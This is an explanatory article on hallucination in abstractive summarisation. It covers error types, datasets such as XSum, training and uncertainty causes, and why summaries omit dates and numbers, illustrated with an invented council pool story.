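# Hallucination in abstractive summarisation: why summaries omit dates and numbers, and what that does to error rates

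## What counts as a hallucination in a summary?

A hallucination is a statement in a summary that the source, the document being summarised, does not support. Studies from the late 2010s found hallucinations in up to 30% of machine-generated summaries. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) reported in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* that the errors most often concerned names, numbers and pronouns. A summariser can avoid many of these errors by keeping to general phrases, but Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020) pointed out in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that a summary without specifics is not very informative.

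### Copying and rewriting

An extractive system selects passages from the source, usually whole sentences, and strings them together. An abstractive system composes new sentences, as a human editor would, and its words need not occur in the source. An invented news item shows the difference:

> Tarnley council voted on 14 March to close the Mill Lane swimming pool. The pool will shut on 30 June. The closure will save the council £240,000 a year. A petition against it drew 3,100 signatures.

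An extractive summary might consist of the first and third sentences. The date and the sum are unchanged because the software copied them. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, regarded extraction as the easier approach because copying large chunks of text secures a basic level of grammar and accuracy. Paraphrase, generalisation and the use of outside knowledge require an abstractive system. Abstractiveness is the degree to which a summary's wording departs from that of its source.

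Here are four abstractive summaries of the pool story:

- Faithful: "Councillors in Tarnley decided on 14 March to shut the Mill Lane pool, a move that will save £240,000 a year. A petition against it gathered 3,100 signatures."
- Intrinsic error: "Councillors in Tarnley decided on 30 June to shut the Mill Lane pool, a move that will save £240,000 a year. A petition against it gathered 3,100 signatures."
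- Extrinsic error: "Councillors in Tarnley decided on 14 March to shut the Mill Lane pool, which opened in 1974. The move will save £240,000 a year. A petition against it gathered 3,100 signatures."
- Vague but faithful: "Councillors in Tarnley have decided to shut the Mill Lane pool. The move will save money but has met opposition."

A faithful summary can reword its source freely. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) do not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the source, as hallucinations. Later papers often adopt their definitions.

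An intrinsic hallucination misuses or contradicts material in the source. A summary of the pool story that dates the vote to 30 June is an example, because the story gives that date as the day the pool shuts. Kryściński and colleagues give a real case, in which a CNN article dated the development of the video game Space Invaders to the late 1970s and the system's summary dated it to 1970. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source neither supports nor contradicts. A summary that says when the pool opened is an example, because the story contains no information about that.

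Intrinsic and extrinsic errors are not always easy to tell apart. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, illustrate the distinction with a report of an earthquake north of the Italian city of Lucca. A summary placed the quake in central Italy, which they class as an intrinsic error, and added that it had killed at least seven people, which they class as extrinsic. But the report also said there were no immediate reports of injuries, so a stricter annotator could fairly call the seven deaths a contradiction, and therefore intrinsic.

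### Support and truth

A summary is faithful if it contains only what the source supports, and factual if what it says is true, whether or not the source mentions it. The two require different checks. As Kryściński and colleagues explain, a fact-checker compares a claim with all available knowledge, whereas someone checking a summary for consistency compares it with one document, which may itself be wrong.

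An unfaithful claim can therefore be true. If the Mill Lane pool did open in 1974, the summary with that date is accurate but still unfaithful, because a reader can't confirm the date from the item. Maynez and colleagues found a real example in summaries of a BBC article about the race for London mayor. The article did not mention the year of the election, but one system's summary and the journalist's own summary both correctly gave it as 2016. Even a claim that contradicts the source can be true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model correctly answers 1998.

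Two studies from the start of the decade differ on how often unsupported additions are true. Maynez and colleagues (2020) found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 summaries by BART, then one of the strongest summarisation models. Of the entities missing from the source, 441 were true and 421 were either false or could not be confirmed, so about half were confirmed as true. Part of the gap is probably because the 2020 annotators judged each summary as a whole, so a single false detail made it erroneous even if its other additions were true, while Cao, Dong and Cheung judged each entity separately. The studies also tested different models, and both predate current large language models.

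Researchers disagree about whether adding something true that isn't in the source is an error. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus in 2020 and accepted true additions themselves. Cao and colleagues argue that such additions can help readers, as when a summary gives the first name and office of a "Mr Juncker" whom the article identifies only by surname. However, someone who has only the source can check whether it supports a claim but not whether the claim is true. The counts for the pool story below treat every unsupported addition as an error, so they include the 1974 claim even if the pool did open that year.

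According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), definitions of hallucination also changed as language models moved from specific tasks to open-ended generation, and one proposal replaced the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction with factuality and faithfulness. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the older sense of "extrinsic", which is content that readers cannot verify against the source. *The Map of Misbelief* instead applies the word to content with no basis in the model's training data, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) combines both meanings in one definition. A rate of "extrinsic hallucination" in a recent paper may therefore measure something quite different from the rate in a 2020 paper.

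### Counting errors and omissions

Zhao and colleagues studied errors in quantities, a term that covers dates, times, percentages, sums of money, measurements, ordinals such as "third" and cardinal numbers such as 3,100. They chose quantities partly because a reader may not notice a wrong one unless it is wildly wrong. In one of their examples, a summary about an eruption of Mount Sinabung in Indonesia put the death toll at 11 or more. The death toll in the article, more than a dozen, was from an earlier eruption in 2014.

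Three measures cover such errors and omissions. The summary error rate is the share of summaries that contain at least one unsupported claim. Claim precision is the share of a summary's claims that the source supports. Coverage is the share of the source's important facts that the summary states correctly, so someone must first choose which facts are important. For the pool story, we count five: the decision to close the pool, the date of the vote, the closing date, the annual saving and the number of signatures.

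| Summary | Any unsupported claim? | Claim precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | No | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Intrinsic error | Yes | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Extrinsic error | Yes | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Vague but faithful | No | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

Two of the four summaries contain an unsupported claim, so the summary error rate for the set is 50%. This measure is strict, because one wrong word makes the whole summary count as an error. When Maynez and colleagues had annotators examine summaries of 500 BBC articles, between 73% and 79% of the one-sentence outputs from each of four systems contained a hallucination. Claim precision is less strict. The source supports 14 of the 16 claims in the pool summaries, or 87.5%. The remaining 12.5% corresponds to what *AraHalluEval* (2025), a test of Arabic-language models, calls hallucination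 density, which is the number of errors divided by the number of factual units. Dividing by factual units makes it fairer to compare models that write at different lengths.

The intrinsic error lowers coverage as well as precision, because the wrong date replaces the right one. The extrinsic error does not affect coverage, because the year of opening was never among the five facts. An omission is something important in the source that the summary leaves out. The faithful summary has one omission, the closing date, and the vague summary has four. The strict count requires the figures, but a lenient judge might give the vague summary credit for mentioning a saving and some opposition, which would raise its coverage to 60%. Coverage is the main measure of informativeness, which is how much of the information a reader needs from the source is in the summary.

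### How a language model writes a summary

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. A token is a word or part of a word. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, such a model can also generate text: the software selects a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To get a summary, a user supplies the source and an instruction as the opening text, and the loop continues until the model produces an end marker. If *x* stands for that opening text and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for the tokens of the summary, the probability of the whole summary is a product:

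P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

Taking the most probable token at every step does not always produce the most probable summary. Suppose the model gives "Councillors" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "Tarnley" 0.4. The most likely next word after "Councillors" is "voted", at 0.4, while the most likely after "Tarnley" is "council", at 0.9. Picking the most probable word each time produces "Councillors voted", with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, even though "Tarnley council" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

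Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial summaries at once. With a beam width of *k*, the software extends each of *k* partial summaries by every possible token, scores the results and keeps the best *k*. With a width of two, "Tarnley" is kept after the first step and "Tarnley council" ranks first after the second. The search ends with several complete candidate summaries, and the system outputs the most probable one or chooses by some other test. Summarisers commonly worked this way around 2020. Jurafsky and Martin describe sampling as the most common method for large language models. The software draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, often after a "temperature" setting has shifted weight towards the likelier tokens. Sampling several times also yields a set of candidates.

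One test for choosing among candidates is entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Entailment software labels a pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment, contradiction or neither. The pool story entails "The council voted in March", contradicts "The vote took place in June" and neither entails nor contradicts "The pool opened in 1974". Kryściński and colleagues define a consistent summary as one in which the source entails every statement. A specific statement entails a more general one, but not the reverse, so a summariser stays faithful when it replaces a correct figure with a vaguer phrase, such as "a saving of £240,000" with "a saving".

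### XSum and CNN/DailyMail

Much of the early evidence on hallucination comes from two collections of news articles. Both pair each article with a human-written reference summary, which researchers use to train a system or score its output.

*A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016) describes how CNN/DailyMail pairs articles from the two outlets with their bullet-point summaries. The version See and colleagues used has about 312,000 pairs. Its articles average 781 tokens, and its summaries average 56 tokens over three or four sentences. See and colleagues' system copied whole sentences from the articles 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the reference summaries.

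Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum to require more rewriting. It contains 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, each with a one-sentence summary. The summary is the article's introductory sentence, written by a journalist who is typically the article's author. XSum removes this sentence from the article and uses the rest as the source. The summaries average 23 words and the articles 431. About 36% of the words in XSum's reference summaries do not appear in the source, compared with 17% in both CNN and DailyMail. For pairs of adjacent words, the figures are 83% for XSum and about 54% for the other two. *To Point or Not to Point* (2021) accordingly treats CNN/DailyMail as biased towards extraction and XSum as biased towards abstraction.

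Zhao and colleagues found at least one quantity in 55% of XSum's examples. Dates were the most common kind, appearing in 29% of summaries, followed by cardinal numbers in 25%, and no other kind reached 10%. XSum uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary. That sentence often contains details that the rest of the article lacks, so many of the reference summaries are unfaithful to their sources.

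## Why do summarisers state things their source does not say?

The best-documented cause is training data. Many systems of the late 2010s and early 2020s learned to add facts missing from the article because the reference summaries they were trained on contained such facts. Other errors arise when a model attaches a detail from the source to the wrong event, fills a gap from general knowledge, or gives several possible next words similar probabilities. Large language models can summarise from an instruction alone, without training on references of this kind. In a 2025 comparison, their summaries were more consistent with the articles than the journalists' own summaries.

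### Unsupported facts in the training data

During training, the software gives a model an article and adjusts it so that each token of the reference summary becomes more probable. The adjustment depends on the loss, which for a single token is

loss(*y*ₜ) = −log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The loss on a token is close to zero when the model gives it a high probability, and grows as that probability falls. Suppose a training example pairs the Mill Lane story with the reference "The Mill Lane pool, which opened in 1974, is to close." If the model gives "pool" a probability of 0.95, the loss on that token is 0.05, using natural logarithms. If it gives "1974" a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.9. Nothing in the story could help a model predict 1974, but training to reduce this large loss still makes the model more likely to put a year there. After thousands of similar examples, it will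 tend to give an opening year for any pool that closes. Maynez and colleagues note that this training does not necessarily reward a model for being faithful.

XSum's references, which are the articles' opening sentences, contain many unsupported details of this kind. Zhao and colleagues found that fewer than 16% of the references in XSum's test set have quantities that also appear in the article. That is a percentage of all references, including those with no quantity. If about 55% of the test references contain a quantity, as in XSum as a whole, fewer than three in ten of those share one with the article. The true level of support is probably a little higher, since "two" in a reference and "2" in the article may not count as a match.

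Maynez and colleagues measured the problem for all kinds of facts. They drew 500 articles at random from the test set and collected four systems' summaries of each, which made 2,500 summaries including the references. Three trained annotators compared each summary with its article and marked every unsupported stretch of words as intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one of the same words, so the rates are conservative.

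| Summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| References | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

PtGen is See and colleagues' system, which can copy words from the article. Narayan and colleagues published TConvS2S with XSum. TranS2S and BertS2S have the same design, but BertS2S started from BERT, a model already trained on a large body of general text.

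The references contain extrinsic hallucinations slightly more often than any of the systems' summaries do. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true, without having them checked. A journalist who adds a date knows it, but a system trained on the journalist's sentences learns that a date belongs there and often has no way to determine which one. The systems also made intrinsic errors, misusing material from the article, at more than twice the rate of the references, so imitating the references can't fully explain those errors.

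Similar rates in references and outputs do not prove that one caused the other. A better test is to train the same model on different references. Srivastava, Bhat and Pedanekar (2023) provide this comparison for BART in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. They used software to find the dates, sums and other entities in each summary and check whether each appeared in the article. The table gives the percentage that did not.

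| | XSum references | BART trained on XSum | CNN/DailyMail references | BART trained on CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 76.7% | 61.7% | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| Sums of money | 86.2% | 70.8% | 16.8% | 0.9% |
| Cardinal numbers | 57.4% | 42.2% | 11.1% | 0.3% |

The choice of training set made a large difference to how often BART hallucinated. The two versions of BART also differed in how much they copied, and a model that copies more has fewer opportunities to invent. Around 85% of the adjacent word pairs in the CNN/DailyMail version's summaries came straight from the article, compared with a little over 20% for the XSum version. BART did not simply reproduce the faults of its references, since nearly one in five dates in the CNN/DailyMail references was missing from the article, compared with fewer than one in fifty in the summaries by the version trained on them. The date figures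 overstate hallucination somewhat, because a date that the summary words differently from the article can count as missing.

### The order of learning

Part of the explanation is that models learn to copy before they learn to add unsupported facts. In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) followed the models BART and PEGASUS through fine-tuning, the further training of a general model on a particular task. They used the datasets XSum, CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum (media interviews). At ten points during training they had each model summarise 800 articles, and a classifier estimated the share of sentences with factual errors.

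On XSum, errors became more common as training went on, although the researchers had expected them to be most common at the start and then fall. BART matched the abstractiveness of the references after only about 10% of training, and PEGASUS after about 30%. From then on, the amount of rewording stayed level while the error rate crept up. ROUGE, a score for the overlap in wording between a summary and its reference, also kept improving, with BART's rising from 41.9 to 44.7, so a developer who watched only that score would have had good reason to continue training.

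Goyal and colleagues illustrate the sequence with an article about a suspect package at an office in Belfast. The model learned early to predict "package", a word in the reference that the article supports. It learned "Party", which the article does not support, much later and with less confidence. One would expect this if copying is a general skill that lowers the loss on almost every example, while unsupported facts have to be learned one by one.

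On CNN/DailyMail, where copying is often enough to match the reference, the models never became as abstractive as their references. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on easy examples, whose references closely follow the article. This would explain why BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries had low rates of missing dates and numbers. Errors there rose and fell with the amount of rewording. Consistent with this, *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors become more frequent as models copy less.

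If unsupported tokens in the references have a high loss late in training, a developer can reduce their influence by ignoring high-loss tokens. Goyal and colleagues tried this on XSum. They trained BART normally for 5,000 steps. For another 5,000, they excluded every token with a loss above the median of recent tokens from the loss calculation, which removed roughly half the tokens. In the Mill Lane example, this would exclude "1974" but keep "pool".

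The second change, the reverse of the first, was meant to make models copy less on CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum. It ignored tokens with a low loss, on the assumption that these were mostly words the model had already learned to copy. Training was normal for 3,000 steps, and for the next 5,000 the training objective excluded tokens whose loss was below the 20th percentile.

Ignoring high-loss tokens lowered the error rate on XSum with little change in ROUGE or abstractiveness, and ignoring low-loss tokens made the other summaries about as abstractive as their references. An older method, which discards whole summaries with a high average loss, did not reduce errors on XSum. Goyal and colleagues suggest that three or four wrong words in a 20-word summary raise the average too little for the summary to be discarded.

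The XSum experiment is good evidence that unsupported references cause hallucination, because the articles, references and model stayed the same and only the loss changed. But the classifier that scored the summaries makes mistakes, and the method is crude. One reference said that the Bristol rugby player Jack Lam had signed a contract until 2018, though the article gave neither his first name nor the year. The method correctly ignored "Jack", "until" and "2018". It also ignored the "flank" in "flanker", another unsupported detail, but kept the "er", which is easy to predict after "flank". The method can also discard a fact that the article supports, because a correct figure can have a high loss if it is hard for the model to predict.

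### Details attached to the wrong event

Clean reference summaries would not prevent every error. For example, Zhao and colleagues trace the wrong death toll in the Mount Sinabung summary to the volcano's earlier eruption.

This could happen because summaries of disasters usually give the number of deaths. Once the model has written "killing at least", a number has to come next, and the article gives a death toll for the same volcano in a sentence that also uses the verb "erupted". To avoid the error, the model has to connect "in 2014" with the deaths and treat the new eruption as a separate event.

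However, the summary gives a figure of at least 11, while the article's "more than a dozen" means at least 13. The summary also reports at least 20 injured and more than 20 missing, and neither 11 nor 20 appears in the passages that Zhao and colleagues print. The sentence may therefore combine a misplaced fact with invented figures, which makes it hard to classify as purely intrinsic or purely extrinsic.

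A summary can also copy a number correctly and still make a false statement. Another article in the same study said that Insurance Premium Tax would rise from 6% to 9.5%. One summary said that car insurance premiums would rise *by* 9.5%. For a policy that costs £100 before tax, the bill would go from £106 to £109.50, an increase of about 3.3%. A check that only looked for "9.5%" in the article would pass the summary. To catch this error, a checker has to compare what each number refers to in the article and in the summary. Zhao and colleagues built HERMAN, a quantity-checking system, to do this.

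Maynez and colleagues attribute intrinsic errors to poor modelling of the document as a whole. Their results for PtGen support this. It can copy words from the article, which gave it the lowest rate of extrinsic hallucination of the four systems, but it had the highest rate of intrinsic hallucination. Copying ensures that a word comes from the article, but not that it is in the right place. In an article about the London mayoral race, Sadiq Khan was a candidate and Boris Johnson was the current mayor. Another system, TranS2S, combined the two and produced "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan".

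*Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty* (Xu, Desai and Durrett, 2020) provides some evidence about how the copying works. It examines attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight a model gives each part of the article when it predicts the next token. When BART and PEGASUS were confident, their attention was concentrated on a few tokens, including the one they had just written and the one they were about to write. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model finds its latest word in the article and copies what follows. That would work well in the middle of a phrase such as "16 felony counts", but it would do little to prevent errors when the article uses similar phrases about two different events.

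### Gaps filled from background knowledge

Sometimes an article lacks a detail that summaries of its kind normally include, and the model supplies one. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, the article said that the footballer Kevin De Bruyne fell awkwardly in a match against Everton and would be out for around 10 weeks. It did not say what he had injured or on which day. According to the reference summary, he hurt his right knee on a Wednesday. BART and PEGASUS both wrote that he had injured his ankle on a Tuesday, and a third model, BRIO, wrote that he had broken a bone in his right foot.

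All three models had learned that sports injury reports name an injury, so they supplied a plausible one. PEGASUS and BRIO also called the competition the Capital One Cup. The article calls it the League Cup, but this addition was correct because Capital One was the sponsor at the time. The sponsor's name appeared in many of the reports the models were trained on, whereas an injury from the previous night could not have appeared in any of them.

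Prior training on general text makes such additions more accurate, though not by much. TranS2S and BertS2S allow a fairly direct comparison because they share a design and only BertS2S had this training. Annotators judged that 3.4% of all TranS2S summaries contained extrinsic hallucinations but were still true, compared with 6.6% for BertS2S. Among summaries with an extrinsic hallucination, 5% were true for TranS2S and about 10% for BertS2S. BertS2S also hallucinated less often overall.

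A model can draw on background knowledge correctly and incorrectly in the same sentence. The system that correctly dated the London mayoral election to 2016 called the Conservative candidate Zac Goldsmith "Zac Goldwin" and had him seeking the Labour nomination. PtGen called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", probably because Nigel Farage led UKIP in those years and the two names often occurred together in the BBC articles it was trained on.

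### Uncertainty about the next token

A model that lacks a fact usually has several candidates for the next token and no strong preference among them. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

H = −Σ P(*v* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) log P(*v* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Suppose a model has written "The Mill Lane pool opened in" and gives each of four possible years a probability of 0.25. The entropy is then log 4, or 1.39. If it has written "a saving of £240,000 a" and gives "year" a probability of 0.97 and three other words 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17.

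van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, used the annotations by Maynez and colleagues to test whether entropy is higher where hallucinations begin. They ran two models over the 500 XSum references and recorded the entropy before each token. For BART, the average was 3.12 at the first token of an unsupported passage and 2.39 at supported tokens. For a smaller model without prior training, the averages were 4.20 and 3.69. An appendix swaps the models' names and puts the last figure at 3.81, but the first unsupported token has the higher entropy in either version.

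The difference in entropy almost disappears after the first token. BART's average entropy for the rest of an unsupported passage was 2.45, barely above its average for supported text. After "flank", the token "er" is easy to predict, and the rest of a wrong name or date may be just as predictable. Software that monitors entropy therefore has only one good chance to detect an unsupported passage, at its first token.

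These figures are limited evidence about hallucination by models because they come from the journalists' sentences. Nobody could predict an unsupported detail in those sentences from the article alone, so even a perfectly faithful model should be uncertain there. To show that uncertain models hallucinate, researchers have to examine what the models write.

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, studied hallucination and uncertainty in two related tasks, describing images and turning tables into sentences. For the tables, they ranked a model's sentences by uncertainty, measured as average entropy, and had people check the top, middle and bottom 5%. The table supported 41.3% of the most uncertain sentences, 78.9% of those in the middle and 99.0% of the least uncertain. The most uncertain sentences were also the least complete,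 with 79.4% covering less than the human reference, compared with 22.2% of the least uncertain.

High entropy can be harmless, however. Xiao and Wang point out that some of it comes from a choice between equally suitable words, and the rest from unsuitable words to which the model gives too much probability. A summary of the pool story could begin with either "Councillors" or "Tarnley" without affecting its faithfulness.

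Training several versions of the same model and comparing their predictions helps separate different sources of uncertainty. If three versions all divide their probability evenly among the same three words, their predictions agree, with each word equally likely. If each version instead gives 98% to a different one of those words and 1% to each of the other two, every prediction is confident, but at least two are wrong if only one word is right. The averaged prediction is the same in both cases, with an entropy of 1.10. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual versions leaves zero in the first case and 0.99 in the second, which measures how much the versions disagree. In image captions, this disagreement had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.36 with hallucination, depending on the model, while the average entropy of the individual versions had a correlation of 0.13 to 0.30. Neither correlation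 is strong enough to identify errors reliably.

Summarisers can also predict numbers with little uncertainty when they copy them from the article. Xu and colleagues found that entropy was lower when summarisers reproduced word pairs from the article than when they wrote new ones, with medians of 0.95 and 2.27 on CNN/DailyMail. Entropy was 0.07 at the number in "16 felony counts" and 0.1 in "April 3". But the study did not check whether the copied figures were in the right place, and a death toll from the wrong eruption could be just as easy to copy.

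Van der Poel and colleagues suspect that uncertain models fall back on words that were common in their training data. Their proposed remedy changes how beam search scores a token whenever the entropy is above a threshold:

score(*y*ₜ) = log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) − λ log P(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The second probability comes from a language model that has not seen the article, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The correction penalises words that would be likely whatever the article said. Its effect on summaries was small and mixed. One automatic measure of factuality rose from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART and from 0.155 to 0.167 for the smaller model, while another fell for both. Van der Poel and colleagues trusted the measure that rose more because its classifier was trained on XSum. Even so, the result only weakly supports the idea that common words are the main problem. *Mitigating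 Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) also addresses the same link between entropy and hallucination.

### Summaries from prompted language models

A large language model can summarise an article from a one-line instruction, so developers need not train it on opening sentences. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) compared such models with older systems on 6,370 English articles from XL-Sum, a collection of BBC articles with summaries taken from the same web pages. XL-Sum's creators reviewed a sample of its English summaries and found that 37% contained information a reader could not infer from the article.

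Four language models were given the prompt "Write a 1-2 sentence summary of the article above." The comparison also included two smaller summarisers, T5-small and a BART model trained on CNN/DailyMail, and TextRank, an algorithm that copies the article's two most central sentences. GPT-3.5-Turbo then listed the facts in each summary and judged whether each fact was consistent with the article.

| Summaries | Share of facts judged consistent |
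|---|---|
| XL-Sum references | 0.686 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.854 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.872 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.874 |
| BART | 0.876 |
| T5-small | 0.876 |
| TextRank | 0.879 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.899 |

TextRank copies whole sentences from the source, so it should score close to 1, and most of the missing 12 points are probably false alarms by the evaluator. The other systems' scores are too close to TextRank's to show which system is most faithful or how often any of them hallucinates. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored highest, but it was also the evaluator, which may have raised its score.

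The gap between the references and everything else is much larger, and the references also came last in a second test, based on yes-or-no questions. They score low because they were written as opening sentences, which have to interest readers in the article and can contain details that the rest of it takes for granted. One reference announced a "£13m Robin Hood-themed attraction" in Sherwood Forest. The £13m figure appears in the article's headline, and none of the seven systems' summaries included it. Human authorship doesn't explain the low score, since a set of higher-quality human summaries of other news articles scored 0.856.

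The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are far more capable, so the study's scores are a poor guide to current error rates. The finding about the references still holds because it concerns the dataset. It suggests that the high rates of hallucination in the XSum studies were due in large part to XSum itself, and that a system not trained on it avoids much of the problem.

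The other causes do not depend on opening sentences. A language model still has to match each figure to the right event when an article describes two eruptions. It also has far more background knowledge than BART had, and this knowledge can override the source, as it did with Google's founding year in *The Map of Misbelief*. In their question-based test, Gilhuly and Shahzad found more apparent hallucinations from Mistral, Llama and Falcon (10% to 11% of questions) than from T5 and BART (7% to 8%). They suggest that models that are better at generating language are also better at making things up. But TextRank, which cannot make anything up, scored nearly 10%, so the difference may well be noise. Language models also choose each token from a probability distribution, so uncertainty remains a cause.

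A company that fine-tunes a language model on news summaries from the web may reintroduce the original cause by training the model on the same kind of opening sentence. Gilhuly and Shahzad ask whether human-written summaries of this sort are impossible examples, which a model can match only by hallucinating.

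## Why do dates and numbers drop out of summaries?

Only some summarisers leave out dates and numbers. On XSum, two systems from 2018 and 2019 included quantities less often than the journalists' reference summaries, while BART included them slightly more often. Some large language models from 2023 used more figures per hundred words than the source, and others used far fewer. Omissions have several likely causes. A short summary has little room for figures, the figures may appear late in the source or only in a table, a model may divide its probability among competing numbers, and training examples or instructions may favour general wording. Researchers have studied the effect of summary length in some detail, but the divided-probability explanation is still a hypothesis.

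### How often summaries contain quantities

Zhao and colleagues counted the quantities in three systems' summaries of the 11,334 articles in XSum's test set. BART included at least one quantity in 6,612 summaries, BERTSUM (a system built on BERT) in 5,486, and TConvS2S in 4,905. The table gives these counts as shares of the test set, but its figures for the references cover all of XSum.

| | Any quantity | Date | Cardinal number | Ordinal | Sum of money |
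|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 55% | 29% | 25% | 8% | 4% |
| BART | 58% | 34% | 26% | 12% | 2% |
| BERTSUM | 48% | 24% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| TConvS2S | 43% | 21% | 18% | 11% | 3% |

BERTSUM and TConvS2S fall 7 and 12 points short of the references. The systems rank in the same order on ROUGE, which measures overlap with the reference, so on this dataset weaker systems left out quantities more often. BART's only clear shortfall is in sums of money. 177 of its summaries mentioned one, compared with about 450 expected at the references' rate. The reason is unclear.

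However, Srivastava and colleagues' results showed that BART matched the references' rate partly by making up dates. The shares in the table measure how often a system writes a quantity, whether or not the article supports it, so coverage could be much lower.

Financial reports are a more demanding test, because much of what readers want from them is figures. In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) had five commercial models from 2023 summarise the management's discussion of results in 1,000 annual reports by US companies. They counted the numbers, excluding dates, in each report and summary. The reports contained about 2.8 numbers per hundred words, compared with 5.0 in summaries by Claude 2.1, 1.4 in those by GPT-4 and 0.4 in those by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.46 numbers per summary, so more than half of its summaries contained none.

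Some kinds of detail survive summarisation much better than others. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) compared 12 models' summaries of 100 civil-rights lawsuits with summaries by legal experts, using a checklist of 26 items. A score of 1 meant that the model's summary and the expert's agreed on an item. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 12, scored 0.97 for the filing date, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 for three items about settlements. Only eight of the cases had settlement terms, so the low scores rest on few examples. The filing-date score is more reliable, and it shows that a date can survive when summaries of that kind conventionally include it.

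*LOOMSUM* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) found worse results for figures in financial summaries. It scored each summary's numbers against a human reference, combining precision and coverage into one score. GPT-5-nano, a small model that received the full text and tables, scored 24 to 25 out of 100 on two sets of English-language reports. A low score can mean that a summary omits the reference's figures or gives different ones. In one clear case of omission, the reference reported a $10.8 million recovery of provisions for credit losses, which helped to raise net interest income to $62.2 million, but the corresponding passage from a system based on GPT-5-nano contained no figure and described future credit losses as uncertain. That system first retrieved selected passages and table rows, so the model may never have received the figures.

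### Omissions of every kind

In *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020) looked at omission more broadly in ten older systems. They assessed the systems on 150 articles from CNN/DailyMail using PolyTope, a scheme for marking errors in summaries by hand. Annotators recorded an omission whenever a summary left out a key point.

| Extractive system | Omissions | Abstractive system | Omissions |
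|---|---|---|---|
| BertSumExt | 185 | BART | 115 |
| SummaRuNNer | 193 | BertSumExtAbs | 213 |
| Lead-3 | 196 | PtGen with repetition control | 256 |
| TextRank | 309 | PtGen | 286 |
| | | Bottom-Up | 287 |
| | | Basic neural system | 329 |

Lead-3 copies the first three sentences of the article, and it omitted fewer key points than every abstractive system except BART. BertSumExt and BertSumExtAbs both use BERT to process the article, but BertSumExtAbs, which writes new sentences, had 28 more omissions than BertSumExt, which selects existing ones. BART also writes its own sentences, yet it had the fewest omissions of any system, about three for every four articles. So even in 2020, abstractive summarisation did not necessarily lead to more omissions.

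PolyTope classes a missing number or time as a critical error, and a missing place or name as a less serious "major" error. But the totals in the table cover omissions of every size, from one number to a whole sentence, so they don't show how many of the missing points were numbers. As in the XSum counts, BART left out the least and the weaker systems left out more.

### Limited length

A date or number usually adds detail to a statement that makes sense without it. "The pool will shut" is clear on its own, but "30 June" means nothing unless the summary also mentions the closure. A writer who is short of space can therefore cut the date and keep the event.

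With a limit of ten words, a summary of the Mill Lane story could read "Tarnley council will close the Mill Lane swimming pool". The one remaining word is not enough to add "on 30 June". With twenty words, the summary could read "Tarnley council will close the Mill Lane swimming pool on 30 June, saving £240,000 a year despite a 3,100-signature petition". This keeps three of the story's four quantities, so a tight limit need not remove them all.

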